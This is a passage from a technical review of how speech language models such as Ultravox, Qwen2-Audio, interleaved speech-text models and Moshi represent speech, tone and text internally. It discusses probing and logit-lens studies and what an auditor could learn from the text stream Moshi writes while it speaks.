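Pitch and energy can be decoded from both models up to their last layers, but erasing them barely affected Ultravox's emotion recognition and lowered its sarcasm accuracy by only 4.0 points. Even random erasure badly hurts emotion recognition, so such a small loss is fairly good evidence that Ultravox makes little use of pitch and energy. It may still use other properties, such as rhythm or the roughness of a voice.

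Qwen2-Audio lost 18.0 points on emotion, which Billa takes as a sign that the model partly uses the sound. But random erasure lowered its score more, by 24.4 points, so the 18.0-point loss may have little to do with pitch and energy in particular.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* by testing the outputs of different models. Their LISTEN test separates the emotion in the words from the emotion in the voice. In one part, actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones, so a model can identify the emotion only from the sound. Another part contains laughter, sighs and similar sounds without words.

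Models often choose "neutral" when they are unsure, so Chen and colleagues compare each accuracy with a baseline that takes such habits into account:

baseline = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ,

where pᵢ is how often the model chooses emotion i and qᵢ is how often it is correct. If a model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and "angry" 20% of the time, and the true shares are 10% and 20%, the baseline is 0.08 + 0.04, or 12%. The table gives accuracy, with the baseline in brackets.

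| Model | Neutral sentence, audio only | Neutral sentence, audio and transcript | Sounds without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% (10.9%) | 19.8% (11.8%) | 22.7% (11.4%) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% (11.3%) | 25.3% (11.8%) | 21.0% (12.6%) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% (11.5%) | 15.2% (12.1%) | 22.7% (11.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% (10.7%) | 24.6% (11.0%) | 18.0% (12.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% (12.8%) | 41.7% (12.9%) | 15.7% (9.3%) |

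All five models do better than their baselines, so they use the voice to some extent, but the words can easily override it. When Qwen2.5-Omni received the neutral transcript along with the audio, its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the audio was just as informative as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved with the transcript.

Chen and colleagues also tested sarcastic clips in which the words and the voice convey different emotions. The models often detected a conflict, but most of their answers were ridicule or frustration, even when the correct emotion was anger, disgust or sadness. Audio-only accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 38.5%, slightly below the 39.0% that would result from always choosing the most common emotion.

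LISTEN measures only the models' answers, so it cannot show whether the models lose the tone of voice during processing or retain it and ignore it. Billa's probes suggest that Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, which Chen and colleagues did not test, retain it and ignore it. Together, the studies indicate that weak use of the voice is common among the models tested, but this explanation has direct support only for Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio.

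### Teaching Ultravox to use emotion

In the follow-up study, Billa describes the text-trained LLM as a mismatched decoder, a term from communication theory for a receiver built for one type of signal that has to interpret another. The resulting loss is an accessibility gap:

gap = I(Z;S) − GMI(S).

Here Z is the hidden representation and S is a property such as emotion. I(Z;S) is the information about S that Z contains, and the generalised mutual information (GMI) is the most that a decoder with fixed scoring rules can extract. The gap between I(Z;S) and GMI measures what a model has received but cannot use, which is different from acoustic surplus, the information that a transcript lacks.

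Billa illustrates the mismatch by removing parts of the adapter's output. In Qwen2-Audio, five directions that hardly vary when the LLM reads text accounted for 97.6% of the variance. Removing them slightly improved the LLM's predictions, lowering its loss by 0.1%. Removing five directions that the audio shares with text, which accounted for only 1.8% of the variance, raised the loss by 1.0%. Most of the variation in the audio input therefore does not help the LLM predict text, although this loss would be a poor measure of performance on tasks where tone matters.

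The clearest evidence that Ultravox can encode a speaker's emotion without using it comes from recordings of actors expressing six emotions. When Billa asked the model to name the emotion, it was right 17.3% of the time, about the same as chance. But a linear probe on the LLM's last layer identified the emotion with 55.7% accuracy.

Billa then trained small additions to the LLM's attention weights on this task and left the encoder and adapter unchanged. Accuracy on new recordings rose to 61.8%, while the probe's accuracy rose only to 63.2%. The LLM received the same input as before, so the emotional information must already have been in that input, and the main change was that the model learned to use it in its answers. The recordings come from a dataset in which 91 actors repeat 12 fixed sentences, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary conversation.

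*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) instead gives the speech LLM information about tone alongside the text. Its system, WhisperPro, takes a vector from the middle of Whisper's decoder for each text token the decoder writes. During training, the system also reconstructs the original spectrogram from these vectors, which helps them retain the sound of the voice. WhisperPro scored 60.5% on emotion and 88.6% on the speaker's gender. The text tokens could give an operator a readable transcript again, but the tone would remain in vectors that need a probe or a similar tool to interpret.

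## Interleaved speech and text models: transcription in the hidden layers

Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio answer in text, so traces of words in their hidden layers are not surprising. Text is less obviously useful to a model that takes in and produces speech tokens. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, examined several such models and found that the written form of a spoken word often becomes readable in the middle layers, although training never included a transcription task. Whether this happens depends heavily on the training data, and the study does not show that the models use the text to produce their output.

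### Sentences that switch between text and speech

The first speech language models learned from recordings alone and were weak at meaning. Many newer ones start from a text LLM and learn from interleaved sequences, in which some words of a sentence appear as text and others as speech tokens. Nguyen, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Spirit LM*, describe a model of this kind that Meta built on Llama 2. One of their examples is the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", which becomes

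(text) the cat → (speech) 3, 7, …, 200 → (text) the mat.

The numbers are HuBERT units for the spoken words "sat on". A marker before each stretch indicates whether text or speech follows. As in an ordinary language model, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

except that each xₜ can be a piece of text or a speech unit.

In interleaved training, each word in a sequence appears as either speech or text, so a model that receives the units for "sat on" does not have to write "sat on" as it would in a transcription task. It does have to predict the written words "the mat" that come next. This is easier if it represents spoken and written words in similar ways, so the training encourages it to link the two forms.

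Preparing the data does require transcripts. Sternberg and colleagues mainly study models from *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025). Maimon and colleagues used Whisper to determine which words each recording contains and when they occur. They then chose random stretches, averaging ten words, to keep as speech until these made up 30% of the words, and turned the rest into text. They chose new stretches on each pass through the data, so a word could be spoken in one pass and written in the next. Interleaved sequences, pure speech and pure text each supplied a third of the training tokens.

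Interleaving improves a model even when its input and output are both speech. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models preferred the correct ending of a short spoken story to a wrong one. The interleaved model reached 61.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for a version trained on speech alone and 50% for guessing. A pipeline of Whisper and Llama 2 reached 75.7%, so much of the LLM's ability was still unavailable through speech.

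The speech units also limit what such a model can learn about tone. When the basic version of Spirit LM continued an emotional recording, the sentiment of its speech matched the original 33% of the time, which is chance level for three categories. The expressive version, which adds separate tokens for pitch and style, raised this to 54% but transcribed speech less accurately. With ten examples in the prompt, its word error rate was 37.9%, compared with 21.9% for the basic version.

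### From speech tokens to text and back

The main model in Sternberg and colleagues' study builds on Llama 3.2 3B and has 28 layers. Its output vocabulary contains Llama's text tokens and 500 speech units, so the logit lens can return either type at any layer. For each spoken word w, the researchers added up the probability of all text tokens at each of the word's positions and took the highest total:

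s(w) = maxᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v),

where i runs over the speech tokens that make up the word and v over the text vocabulary. They computed the same score for the speech vocabulary.

Speech tokens dominated in layers 0 to 2. Text tokens then dominated until about layer 25, and speech tokens dominated again in layers 26 to 28, where the model has to predict its next speech unit. With written input, text tokens dominated in every layer.

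This pattern could arise partly because there are far more text tokens than speech units. If the output layer could not interpret a middle layer's vector and gave every token the same probability, nearly all of the total would go to text. Sternberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the 200 most probable tokens, which prevents thousands of tiny probabilities from adding up to a large one. But even 200 tokens chosen at random would be mostly text. A better test is whether the text tokens match the words in the recording.

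### Recovering the spoken word

To find out, the researchers used a measure called Recall@10. At every layer and every position within a spoken word, a decoding method lists its ten best candidates. The word counts as recovered if the correct text token appears in any of these lists:

Recall@10 = recovered words / all tested words.

If a word consists of several text tokens, only the first one has to match.

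This measure is lenient because the median word lasts six speech tokens, which across 28 layers gives nearly 170 lists in which the right answer could appear. For each spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues therefore scored 20 control words of similar frequency in the same way. If a method lists common words everywhere, the control words will also score well.

They decoded the hidden representations in three ways. The logit lens depends on the model's output layer, so it can miss words that the middle layers encode in another format. The latent lens avoids this by comparing hidden representations with each other. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, developed it for models that combine images and text. They ran millions of captions through the language model and stored the hidden representations of the words in context. For a representation h from an image, they then looked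 for the stored representations r with the highest cosine similarity,

cos(h, r) = h·r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖),

which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Averaged over 15 models, this gave an interpretable description for 68% of the image representations, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Sternberg and colleagues simplified the method for speech by averaging all stored occurrences of a word into one vector per layer.

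Their third method was a linear probe with an output vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens. They trained it on five million speech-token positions labelled with the correct word.

The table shows how often each method recovered the current word in 2,100 natural recordings from seven collections, with the control in brackets where the paper reports one.

| Model | Logit lens | Latent lens | Linear probe |
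|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one third interleaved | 71.7% | 40.3% (6.3%) | 89.4% (8.2%) |
| Llama, two thirds interleaved | 57.7% | 51.7% (6.8%) | 87.7% (10.6%) |
| Qwen2.5, one third interleaved | 40.8% | 43.6% (5.7%) | 88.0% (2.9%) |

Sternberg and colleagues plot the control for the logit lens only on short synthetic prompts, where it also scores far below the correct words. Word frequency therefore cannot explain the results.

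Which model is easiest to read depends on the method. The logit lens works best on the first Llama model and the latent lens on the second, while the probe works about equally well on all three. Word identity is probably available to a similar degree in all three models, but in formats that suit the two lenses differently. The probe's high scores should be interpreted cautiously, because it was trained on labelled speech and is in effect a small word recogniser attached to the model.

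Stricter scoring lowers the figures. On the synthetic prompts, the logit lens recovered 61.7% of words in the first Llama model when a match at any position counted, but only 33.9% at the word's final speech token and 9.2% at its first. The correct token usually appeared at just one or two positions within a word. It also tended to disappear quickly, and only 37.7% of the recovered words stayed readable for five or more layers.

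### Which training makes the text readable

Sternberg and colleagues then trained more versions of the Llama model with the same settings but different data or starting points. The table gives Recall@10 for the current word, measured with the logit lens on the synthetic prompts.

| Starting point | Training data | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text LLM (official model) | One third interleaved | 61.88% |
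| Text LLM (the researchers' own run) | One third interleaved | 48.75% |
| Text LLM | Two thirds interleaved | 49.06% |
| Text LLM | Five sixths interleaved | 2.66% |
| Text LLM | Speech and text, no interleaving | 3.75% |
| Text LLM | Speech only | 0.16% |
| Random weights | One third interleaved | 2.19% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, no interleaving | 5.78% |

Text became readable only in models that both started from a text LLM and learned from interleaved data. The first two rows of the table use the same recipe but differ by 13 points, so small differences mean little, but the gap between roughly 50% and 3% is much too large to dismiss this way.

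The low score with five sixths interleaved is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that the model may have received too little pure speech and pure text. This is a guess based on one model, and repeating the run would show whether the result is reliable.

Nguyen and colleagues had found related evidence in Spirit LM. The hidden representations of spoken and written versions of the same words became more similar between layers 2 and 20, but only with interleaved training. Showing the model each written word next to its spoken version worked less well than interleaving, even though such pairs directly indicate which sounds and letters belong together. Nguyen and colleagues think interleaving works better because it preserves the natural order of the sentence.

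The low-scoring models in the table may still encode words. Sternberg and colleagues used only the logit lens for this comparison, because it requires less computation and the three methods had given broadly similar results before. But those earlier results all came from models initialized from a text LLM and trained on interleaved speech and text. A model trained only on speech may still distinguish "lime" from "line" in a form unrelated to Llama's text vocabulary, and a linear probe might find it.

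Readable text is thus a by-product of particular training choices, not a general property of speech-to-speech models. A developer who changes the data mix to improve the voice could make the hidden text unreadable without noticing. Anyone who relies on this readout for monitoring would have to retest it on each new version of the model.

### What an auditor could learn from "lime" and "line"

In one example, the researchers played the single word "lime" to the official Llama model, and the logit lens first produced "lie" and then "line". For other words, the lens produced shorter words before the full one: "king" for "kingdom", "why" for "white", and "tea" and then "teach" for "teacher". These partial readings make sense because the model receives a word one speech token at a time, and the beginning of "kingdom" sounds like "king".

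If a user asks a shopping assistant for limes and it orders fishing line, an auditor who finds "line" in the hidden layers has a plausible explanation, but it needs further testing. The same misreading may also occur when the assistant orders limes correctly, in which case it does not determine the order. The auditor could check this by collecting examples of both correct and incorrect orders. A stronger test would be to copy in hidden representations from a clearer recording of "lime" and see whether the order changes.

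In a pipeline, the language model receives only the transcript, whereas later layers of the interleaved model can use everything in the hidden representation, including information that the logit lens does not show.

The auditor also has to decide which of the many decoded tokens to believe. Recall@10 is measured by searching the lists for the correct word, which an auditor without a transcript doesn't know. The researchers' diagrams make the text look clearer than it would be in practice, because they label only the most probable *relevant* token at each position. Reading the lists at the end of a word would avoid most partial forms such as "king", but the correct token is among the top ten there only about a third of the time.

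Some decoded words were never spoken. When the model received "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens also decoded "London". Across the synthetic prompts, the official model's hidden layers contained the next word in 23.9% of cases and the missing answer in 41.6%, again by Recall@10. The researchers did not find that transcription consistently comes before prediction. An auditor therefore cannot safely treat "London" as evidence that the user mentioned the city.

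Repeatedly finding a word with the logit lens at the position where it was spoken is reasonable evidence that the model encoded it. Failing to find the word is only weak evidence that the model didn't encode it, because on the synthetic prompts the logit lens missed 38% of the words in the official model, while the linear probe missed only 12%.

### Readable text and factual knowledge

If a model uses its internal text to answer questions, models with more readable internal text might also get more facts right. Sternberg and colleagues tested this with pairs of spoken sentences such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red". A model answers correctly if it assigns a higher probability to the true sentence.

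Across their models, word recovery and factual accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.70. This statistic compares rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, n is the number of models and no models are tied. A value of 1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically. The reported p-value of 0.0053 fits a sample of about 14 models.

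The researchers state that the correlation does not establish a causal link. There may be a common cause, since starting from a text LLM gives a model both factual knowledge and a text vocabulary that the logit lens can read. To test for a causal link, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the internal text and measure the effect on the answers. Billa attempted something similar in erasure experiments on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, but the erasure probably disrupted the models' ability to answer at all.

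Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, carried out a causal experiment on Spirit LM. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that locates where a model retrieves a fact. They first ran a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is" normally and stored the hidden values. Then they added noise to the representation of "Italy", which makes the answer "Rome" less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one component's original value. The effect of that component is

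IE = P(correct answer | noise, one value restored) − P(correct answer | noise).

If the noise reduces the probability of "Rome" from 80% to 10% and restoring one value raises it to 50%, the effect is 0.4.

For written prompts, the pattern closely matched that of Llama 2, the model Spirit LM was built from. The effects were strongest at the final token in the upper layers and around the subject of the sentence ("Italy"), especially in the feed-forward sublayers. Training on speech had left the mechanism for recalling facts from written prompts largely intact. For spoken versions of the prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject.

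The weaker effects for speech suggest that Spirit LM does not fully convert speech into text in its middle layers. If it did, and then retrieved facts exactly as it does for written input, the effects from that point on should look similar for speech and text. But the weak effects could come partly from the method. A spoken name covers many speech tokens, so restoring one of them may achieve little while the others remain noisy. Modica and colleagues say that they cannot separate noise in the experiment from a poor mapping between speech and text. Their prompts were also synthetic, and a small version of Whisper transcribed them with a word error rate of 19%, so some names may have been unclear.

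### Why spoken questions are harder

Models often answer a question less accurately when it is spoken than when it is written, which researchers call the modality gap. The gap is often large, though it should be small if speech becomes something like text in the middle layers. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the processing of spoken and written questions diverges. They tested four models that accept audio, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, and compared the written answers each model gave when the same questions were presented as speech and as text.

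On a set of reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% with written questions and 59.9% with spoken ones. A pipeline that gave the same model a transcript of the speech scored 67.4%, recovering more than half of the loss. On a test of general knowledge, however, the pipeline scored 59.2%, compared with 70.2% for direct speech. The reasoning gap came mostly from puzzles about a chain of people who may or may not be telling the truth, where accuracy fell from 89.6% with written questions to 52.0% with spoken ones, close to chance.

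To compare the hidden representations, the researchers matched each written word to the corresponding stretch of speech and computed

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

K contains the similarities between all pairs of positions in the speech version, L contains the same for the text version, and both are centred around zero. The score is 1 if the two versions have the same pattern of similarities. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the speech and text representations aligned well in the middle layers. Qwen2-Audio had no clear band of alignment, so a single explanation may not fit all models.

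The researchers also used the logit lens to track how strongly each layer favours the correct answer:

margin = q(correct answer) − q(strongest wrong answer),

where q is a probability among the possible answers. They looked at the last six layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. On the 233 questions that the model answered correctly only in writing, the average margin was 0.135 higher for text. On the 107 that it answered correctly only from speech, the margin was 0.230 higher for speech. Some difference is almost inevitable because the researchers grouped the questions by which version succeeded, and the last layers are close to the final answer. But the result does show that similar representations in the middle layers can still lead to different answers. An auditor who finds the right words there cannot assume that the model will answer as if someone had typed them.

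Attention may be part of the explanation. Just before Qwen2.5-Omni answers, its late layers spread their attention over several times as many tokens for speech as for text. When Hsu and colleagues concentrated the attention on fewer speech tokens, the model separated the possible answers more strongly. However, they measured the size of the separation regardless of which answer was ahead, so the experiment does not show that more focused attention improves accuracy.

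Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, emphasise the geometry of the hidden representations instead. They trained eight speech models from four LLMs and found that scores dropped by about 25% on average from the original LLM on text to the speech model on audio. They split this drop into 8.79% from abilities lost during training and 16.46% from the difference between spoken and written input. In deeper layers, speech and text vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions but moved further apart because their lengths diverged. Models whose speech and text vectors had more similar directions tended to have smaller performance gaps. This relationship was strong when training changed only small additions to the LLM (R² = 0.75) and weaker when it changed all the weights (R² = 0.39).

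Xiang and colleagues could correct some difficult answers by adjusting the direction or length of selected speech vectors. Hsu and colleagues made a broader adjustment, giving Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors the same average and spread as its text vectors at the input layer, but accuracy on the reasoning tasks fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. Making speech vectors more like text vectors can evidently remove something the model needs.

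When Hsu and colleagues played the reasoning questions 1.2 times as fast, Qwen2.5-Omni's overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. The model correctly answered 61 of the 178 questions it had previously got right only in writing, but it also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly at the original speed. A separate recogniser had correctly transcribed the original recordings of 50 of those 61 questions, so poor intelligibility is unlikely to be the main reason for the mistakes.

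## Moshi: a speaking model that also writes its words as text

Moshi, a speech-to-speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, writes its words as ordinary text while it speaks, so they can be read without the logit lens that Sternberg and colleagues needed to find words in the hidden layers of interleaved models. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) call this text stream the inner monologue. They added it to improve the speech, not to make the model easier to inspect, and it roughly tripled Moshi's accuracy on spoken questions.

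Moshi is also full-duplex, so it can handle overlapping speech. Arora and colleagues describe it as the first open-source dialogue system of its kind that runs in real time.

### What happens in 80 milliseconds

Moshi works in steps of 80 ms, or 12.5 steps a second. At each step, a codec called Mimi turns 80 ms of sound into eight speech tokens, and it can also turn such tokens back into sound. Each token is one of 2,048 codes, which takes 11 bits because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The data rate for one voice is therefore

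12.5 steps × 8 tokens × 11 bits = 1,100 bits per second,

or 1.1 kilobits per second.

The first of the eight tokens mainly reflects which speech sounds the audio contains, because the researchers trained it to resemble the representations of WavLM, a relative of HuBERT. The other seven tokens carry most of the detail that Mimi needs to rebuild the voice.

Two networks generate Moshi's output. The larger one has 7 billion parameters and started as Helium, a text LLM that Kyutai built for the purpose. It runs once per step and combines everything from earlier steps (the user's audio tokens, Moshi's own audio tokens and Moshi's text) into a vector z. Moshi chooses a text token w directly from z. A much smaller network then chooses the audio tokens a₁ to a₈ one after another:

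p(w | z), then p(aₖ | z, w, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁) for k = 1 to 8.

Each audio token thus depends on both the text token Moshi has just chosen and z, which contains much more than the text. Moshi also predicts the user's next eight tokens, but in a live conversation the system discards these predictions and uses the real audio.

The large network processes the eight tokens of one voice together, so it needs 12.5 passes for each second of sound, rather than the 100 it would need to process them separately. According to Kyutai (2024), this is few enough to run in real time on one L4 graphics processor or an M3 MacBook Pro.

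The design has a theoretical latency of 160 ms. Mimi has to wait 80 ms for a complete slice of sound, and Moshi produces the seven detail tokens one step after the first token for the same sound, which adds another 80 ms. In practice, the latency is about 200 ms on an L4 GPU, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Producing all eight tokens in the same step would avoid the second 80 ms delay, but it made the speech less coherent.

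These figures describe how soon Moshi can react to a sound. They are not the average wait for an answer, because Moshi may remain silent for many steps before it starts to speak.

### Why most of the text is padding

A second of spoken English contains about three or four text tokens, but Moshi's text stream has 12.5 positions per second. Moshi fills the remaining positions with a padding token that stands for no word. In conversational English, padding makes up about 65% of the stream.

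The researchers used Whisper to find when each word in the training data begins. Moshi runs at 12.5 steps per second, so if the word "nine" starts 1.6 seconds into a recording, its text token goes at step 20 (1.6 × 12.5 = 20). Padding fills the steps until the next word, except for the last one, which holds a special marker that signals the end of the padding. The marker lets Moshi predict when the next word starts and then which word it is, which is easier than predicting both at once.

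When Moshi is silent, its text stream contains only padding. Inserting the end-of-padding marker makes Moshi start talking immediately. Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, note that inserting padding keeps Moshi silent. The text stream can therefore control at least when Moshi speaks.

### What the text stream adds, and what it costs

Défossez and colleagues first tested the text stream by giving partly trained models three seconds of speech to continue. They transcribed the continuations with Whisper and used a small language model to measure how unpredictable each transcript was. Adding the text stream lowered this score from 3.65 to 2.77 and increased the average transcript length from 602 to 1,920 characters. If the score is the usual average per token in natural logarithms, the drop is equivalent to going from about 38 equally likely choices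 per token to about 16.

Longer transcripts are a good sign here because weak speech models tend to fall silent. But length may explain part of the better score, since later words are easier to predict when more text comes before them. The measure also doesn't account for how the speech sounds.

The benefit is easier to interpret in the second test, which used spoken questions. The last column shows how Helium performed on the written versions.

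| Test | Moshi without text stream | Moshi with text stream | Helium, written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

Moshi is also trained on ordinary written text for half of its main training stage, which could have produced some of the gain. But a version with the text stream and without this extra training still scored 61.3% on Llama Questions and 18.3% on TriviaQA, so the text stream seems to matter most.

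The large remaining gap on TriviaQA may come partly from the style of the questions. Moshi had trouble with multi-sentence questions and with unusual phrasing such as "a keloid is a type of what?" Its final training used casual conversations, which rarely contain such questions.

The text stream adds little computation when the model runs. Défossez and colleagues count 17 tokens per step instead of 16, including the predictions of the user's audio, and the large network runs once per step either way. Preparing the data takes more work because the text stream requires transcripts with word timings, which the researchers obtained by running Whisper on about 7 million hours of audio.

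### Does a readable output have to reduce quality?

Moshi shows that it does not. Défossez and colleagues describe the text as a scaffold for the speech. The text plausibly helps because Helium learned its facts and grammar from text, so choosing a text token first makes this knowledge easier to use. The audio tokens then mostly supply pronunciation and voice. UnitY's text-first design had a similar benefit in translation.

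Some models, such as SpeechGPT, write a complete answer before they begin to speak. Their text is as readable as Moshi's, but the user has to wait for it. Moshi avoids this delay by writing one text token per step while it speaks.

Mimi shows a conflict between readable structure and audio quality. In a test of how well its first token distinguishes similar syllables, such as "beg" and "bag", the error rate was 23.3% without the training on WavLM. In a conventional design, where each code corrects what the previous codes missed, the training lowered the error rate to 6.5% but reduced the audio quality, which listeners rated at 57.8 out of 100.

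The researchers then separated the first token from the other seven, so that it no longer had to be the basis for the fine detail. The rating rose to 64.0, while the error rate increased only to 8.1%. A different training objective later raised the rating to 81.0, with an error rate of 8.7%. Much of the conflict thus came from design choices the researchers could change.

### What a log of the text stream leaves out

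An operator can store the text stream to get a list of Moshi's words with their approximate times. This list is much easier to read than hidden representations and does not require an extra speech recogniser, but it leaves out the user's words.

Suppose a user asks about the "last train" and Moshi replies, "It leaves at nine." If the fast train leaves at nine but the last train doesn't, Moshi may have mistaken "last" for "fast", or it may have interpreted the question correctly and given the wrong time. We can't tell which from the text stream, because it contains only Moshi's reply.

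Défossez and colleagues left out the user's words because transcribing them in real time would be hard and relying on an outside recogniser would go against the end-to-end design. A later version of Moshi that looks up information needs both sides of the conversation to form a search query. According to the model page for Kyutai's *moshika rag candle bf16*, this version takes Moshi's words from the text stream and the user's words from a separate recogniser. The recogniser adds the user's missing words to the log, but with the usual weakness of an outside transcript.

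The text stream also omits tone of voice. Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi for harmful language on a standard set of prompts, and it scored 83.05 out of 100 for safety. They examined only the text and acknowledge that irony and tone can change its meaning.

The text also doesn't show the speaker's identity, so detecting a change of voice requires the audio. The researchers generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a synthetic user, then used a speaker-recognition model to check whether Moshi kept its own voice. In 133 of 10,382 segments (1.3%), Moshi's voice was closer to the other speaker's reference recording than to its own.

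### Do the text and the audio agree?

The text is useful as a record only if Moshi says the words it writes. The design encourages this because the network that generates the audio receives each text token. In the first Translatotron, by contrast, the part that generated the speech did not receive the phonemes.

However, Moshi's audio doesn't have to match its text. The vector z also influences every audio token, and the researchers trained Moshi to cope with missing text. In the main training stage, they hid text tokens with a probability of 30% and shifted the text by up to 0.6 seconds in either direction, so it sometimes came after the matching sound. Later stages aligned the two streams again, but Moshi had already learned to produce speech without relying on every text token.

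Mistakes in the training transcripts could also cause disagreement. If Whisper left out a hesitation or transcribed a name wrongly, Moshi was trained on a recording that did not match its text. It may have learned to allow small mismatches.

One way to measure agreement is to transcribe Moshi's audio with a separate recogniser and compare the result with the text stream:

disagreement = (wrong + missing + extra words) / words in the text stream.

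If the text is "it leaves at nine" and the transcript is "it leaves at five", one word in four differs, so the disagreement is 25%. But Moshi might have said "nine" and the recogniser misheard it. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by running the recogniser on similar speech with known words, and they can ask people to listen to the passages that differ. People should also listen to some passages that appear to agree, because recognisers tend to replace unlikely words with likely ones, as Whisper did with "white lice". A transcript may therefore match the text even when Moshi said something else.

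An overall percentage can also hide the errors that matter most. A missing "well" and a missing "not" count equally, although only the missing "not" reverses the meaning. An auditor would want separate figures for names, numbers and negations.

A second method tests whether the text influences the audio. Researchers can replace "nine" in the text stream with "five" just before Moshi speaks and check which word it says. If Moshi usually says the inserted word, the text strongly affects the speech, though Moshi could still occasionally depart from its own text in normal use. The test should also include replacements that fit the conversation as well as the original word, since Moshi may handle an absurd word differently.

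The Moshi paper's closest measurement of how well speech matches text comes from a related text-to-speech model. Défossez and colleagues gave this model the written words and trained it to produce the audio two seconds later. A speech recogniser's transcript of the audio had a word error rate of 4.7%, which includes the recogniser's own mistakes. This shows that the architecture can follow a given text closely. In conversation, however, Moshi generates its own words, and its audio doesn't lag the text by two seconds, so its speech and text could disagree more or less often.

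The researchers also found cases where the text was silent but the audio was not. They were studying compressed versions of Moshi, which store the model's weights with fewer bits, and looked for problems in windows of about five seconds. For each window, they calculated the entropy of the tokens:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the window taken up by token v. If the text consists only of padding, its entropy is zero. Moshi's audio should then have low entropy too, because silence uses only a small set of codes. High audio entropy with zero text entropy means that Moshi produced sound without writing anything.

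In one version compressed to 3 bits, this happened in 5.9% of windows. The researchers call it background noise, but entropy alone is not enough to tell noise from speech that is missing from the text. The uncompressed model was much more reliable, with no detected problems of any type in 95.8% of windows. Operators often compress models to save memory, so they would need to recheck the agreement on the version they use.

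### Writing whole sentences before saying them

Moshi's word-by-word timing breaks each sentence into short pieces separated by padding. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLM-Audio* that this weakens the language model, which learned from continuous text. The format also requires accurate timings for every word. *TurnGuide* (2025), which applied Moshi's format to another speech model, had to use Whisper to obtain them.

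FLM-Audio, first released in 2025, keeps most of Moshi's architecture but writes each sentence without gaps between words. The speech starts about two steps after the text. The model finishes writing the sentence before it finishes speaking it, then outputs a waiting token until the speech catches up. The training data needs timings only for whole sentences.

Yao and colleagues compared the two formats by training otherwise similar models on 5% of their main speech data. The model using continuous sentences had a word error rate of 18.2% in transcription, against 22.3% for the model using word-by-word text. It also scored higher on a test of commonsense sentence completion, at 61.6% against 58.3%. The paper is inconsistent about which speech dataset it used for the error rates. More importantly, both models produced text after receiving speech, so the experiment does not show which format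 is better for generating speech.

The complete FLM-Audio model used about 1 million hours of audio in its main speech training, much less than Moshi used, and scored 56.3% on Llama Questions before its last training stage. Yao and colleagues list two scores for Moshi from different sources, 43.7% and 62.3%, so FLM-Audio's score is higher than one and lower than the other. The models also started from different LLMs, so the format of the text is only one possible reason for any difference between them.

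Continuous sentences help an auditor because the model finishes writing each one before it finishes saying it. A sentence of 20 text tokens takes 20 steps, or 1.6 seconds, to write but about six seconds to say. A filter could read the whole sentence and stop the audio before the user hears the end.

The disadvantage is that the log may contain words the user never heard. If the user interrupts after three seconds, the text is complete but roughly half of the sentence is still unspoken. Yao and colleagues train the model to stop both streams soon after an interruption, but the words already written stay in the log. An operator would have to check the log against the audio to find where the speech ended. This problem is much smaller with Moshi's word-by-word format, because the text can run only slightly ahead of the speech.

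The speech can follow the text closely in this design too. Yao and colleagues measured word error rates of 2.95% in English and 2.10% in Chinese for the final model's speech on standard text-to-speech tests. As with Moshi's reading variant, these tests do not measure how often the speech departs from the text the model writes during a conversation.

FLM-Audio also learned to write down the user's words in one training stage, which helped it learn to understand speech. Without this stage, its score for following instructions fell from 6.58 to 4.59 out of 10. In the final stage, the researchers removed the user's words from the text stream so that the model could reply as quickly as Moshi, and the finished model no longer transcribes the user.

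### Written reasoning while the user is still talking

Shih and colleagues instead added more text to Moshi's stream. Their version writes a transcript of the user's question, then a chain of reasoning, and finally the words of its answer. It stays silent while writing the first two. They trained it on written reasoning exercises that they had reworded for speech and converted to audio with a synthesiser.

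The next table shows the share of spoken questions that each version answered correctly. The first five tests require reasoning, and the last mainly tests factual knowledge.

| Test | Original Moshi | Reasoning, no user transcript | Reasoning and user transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, easy | 30.2% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Science, hard | 21.5% | 44.0% | 59.8% |
| Social situations | 22.8% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
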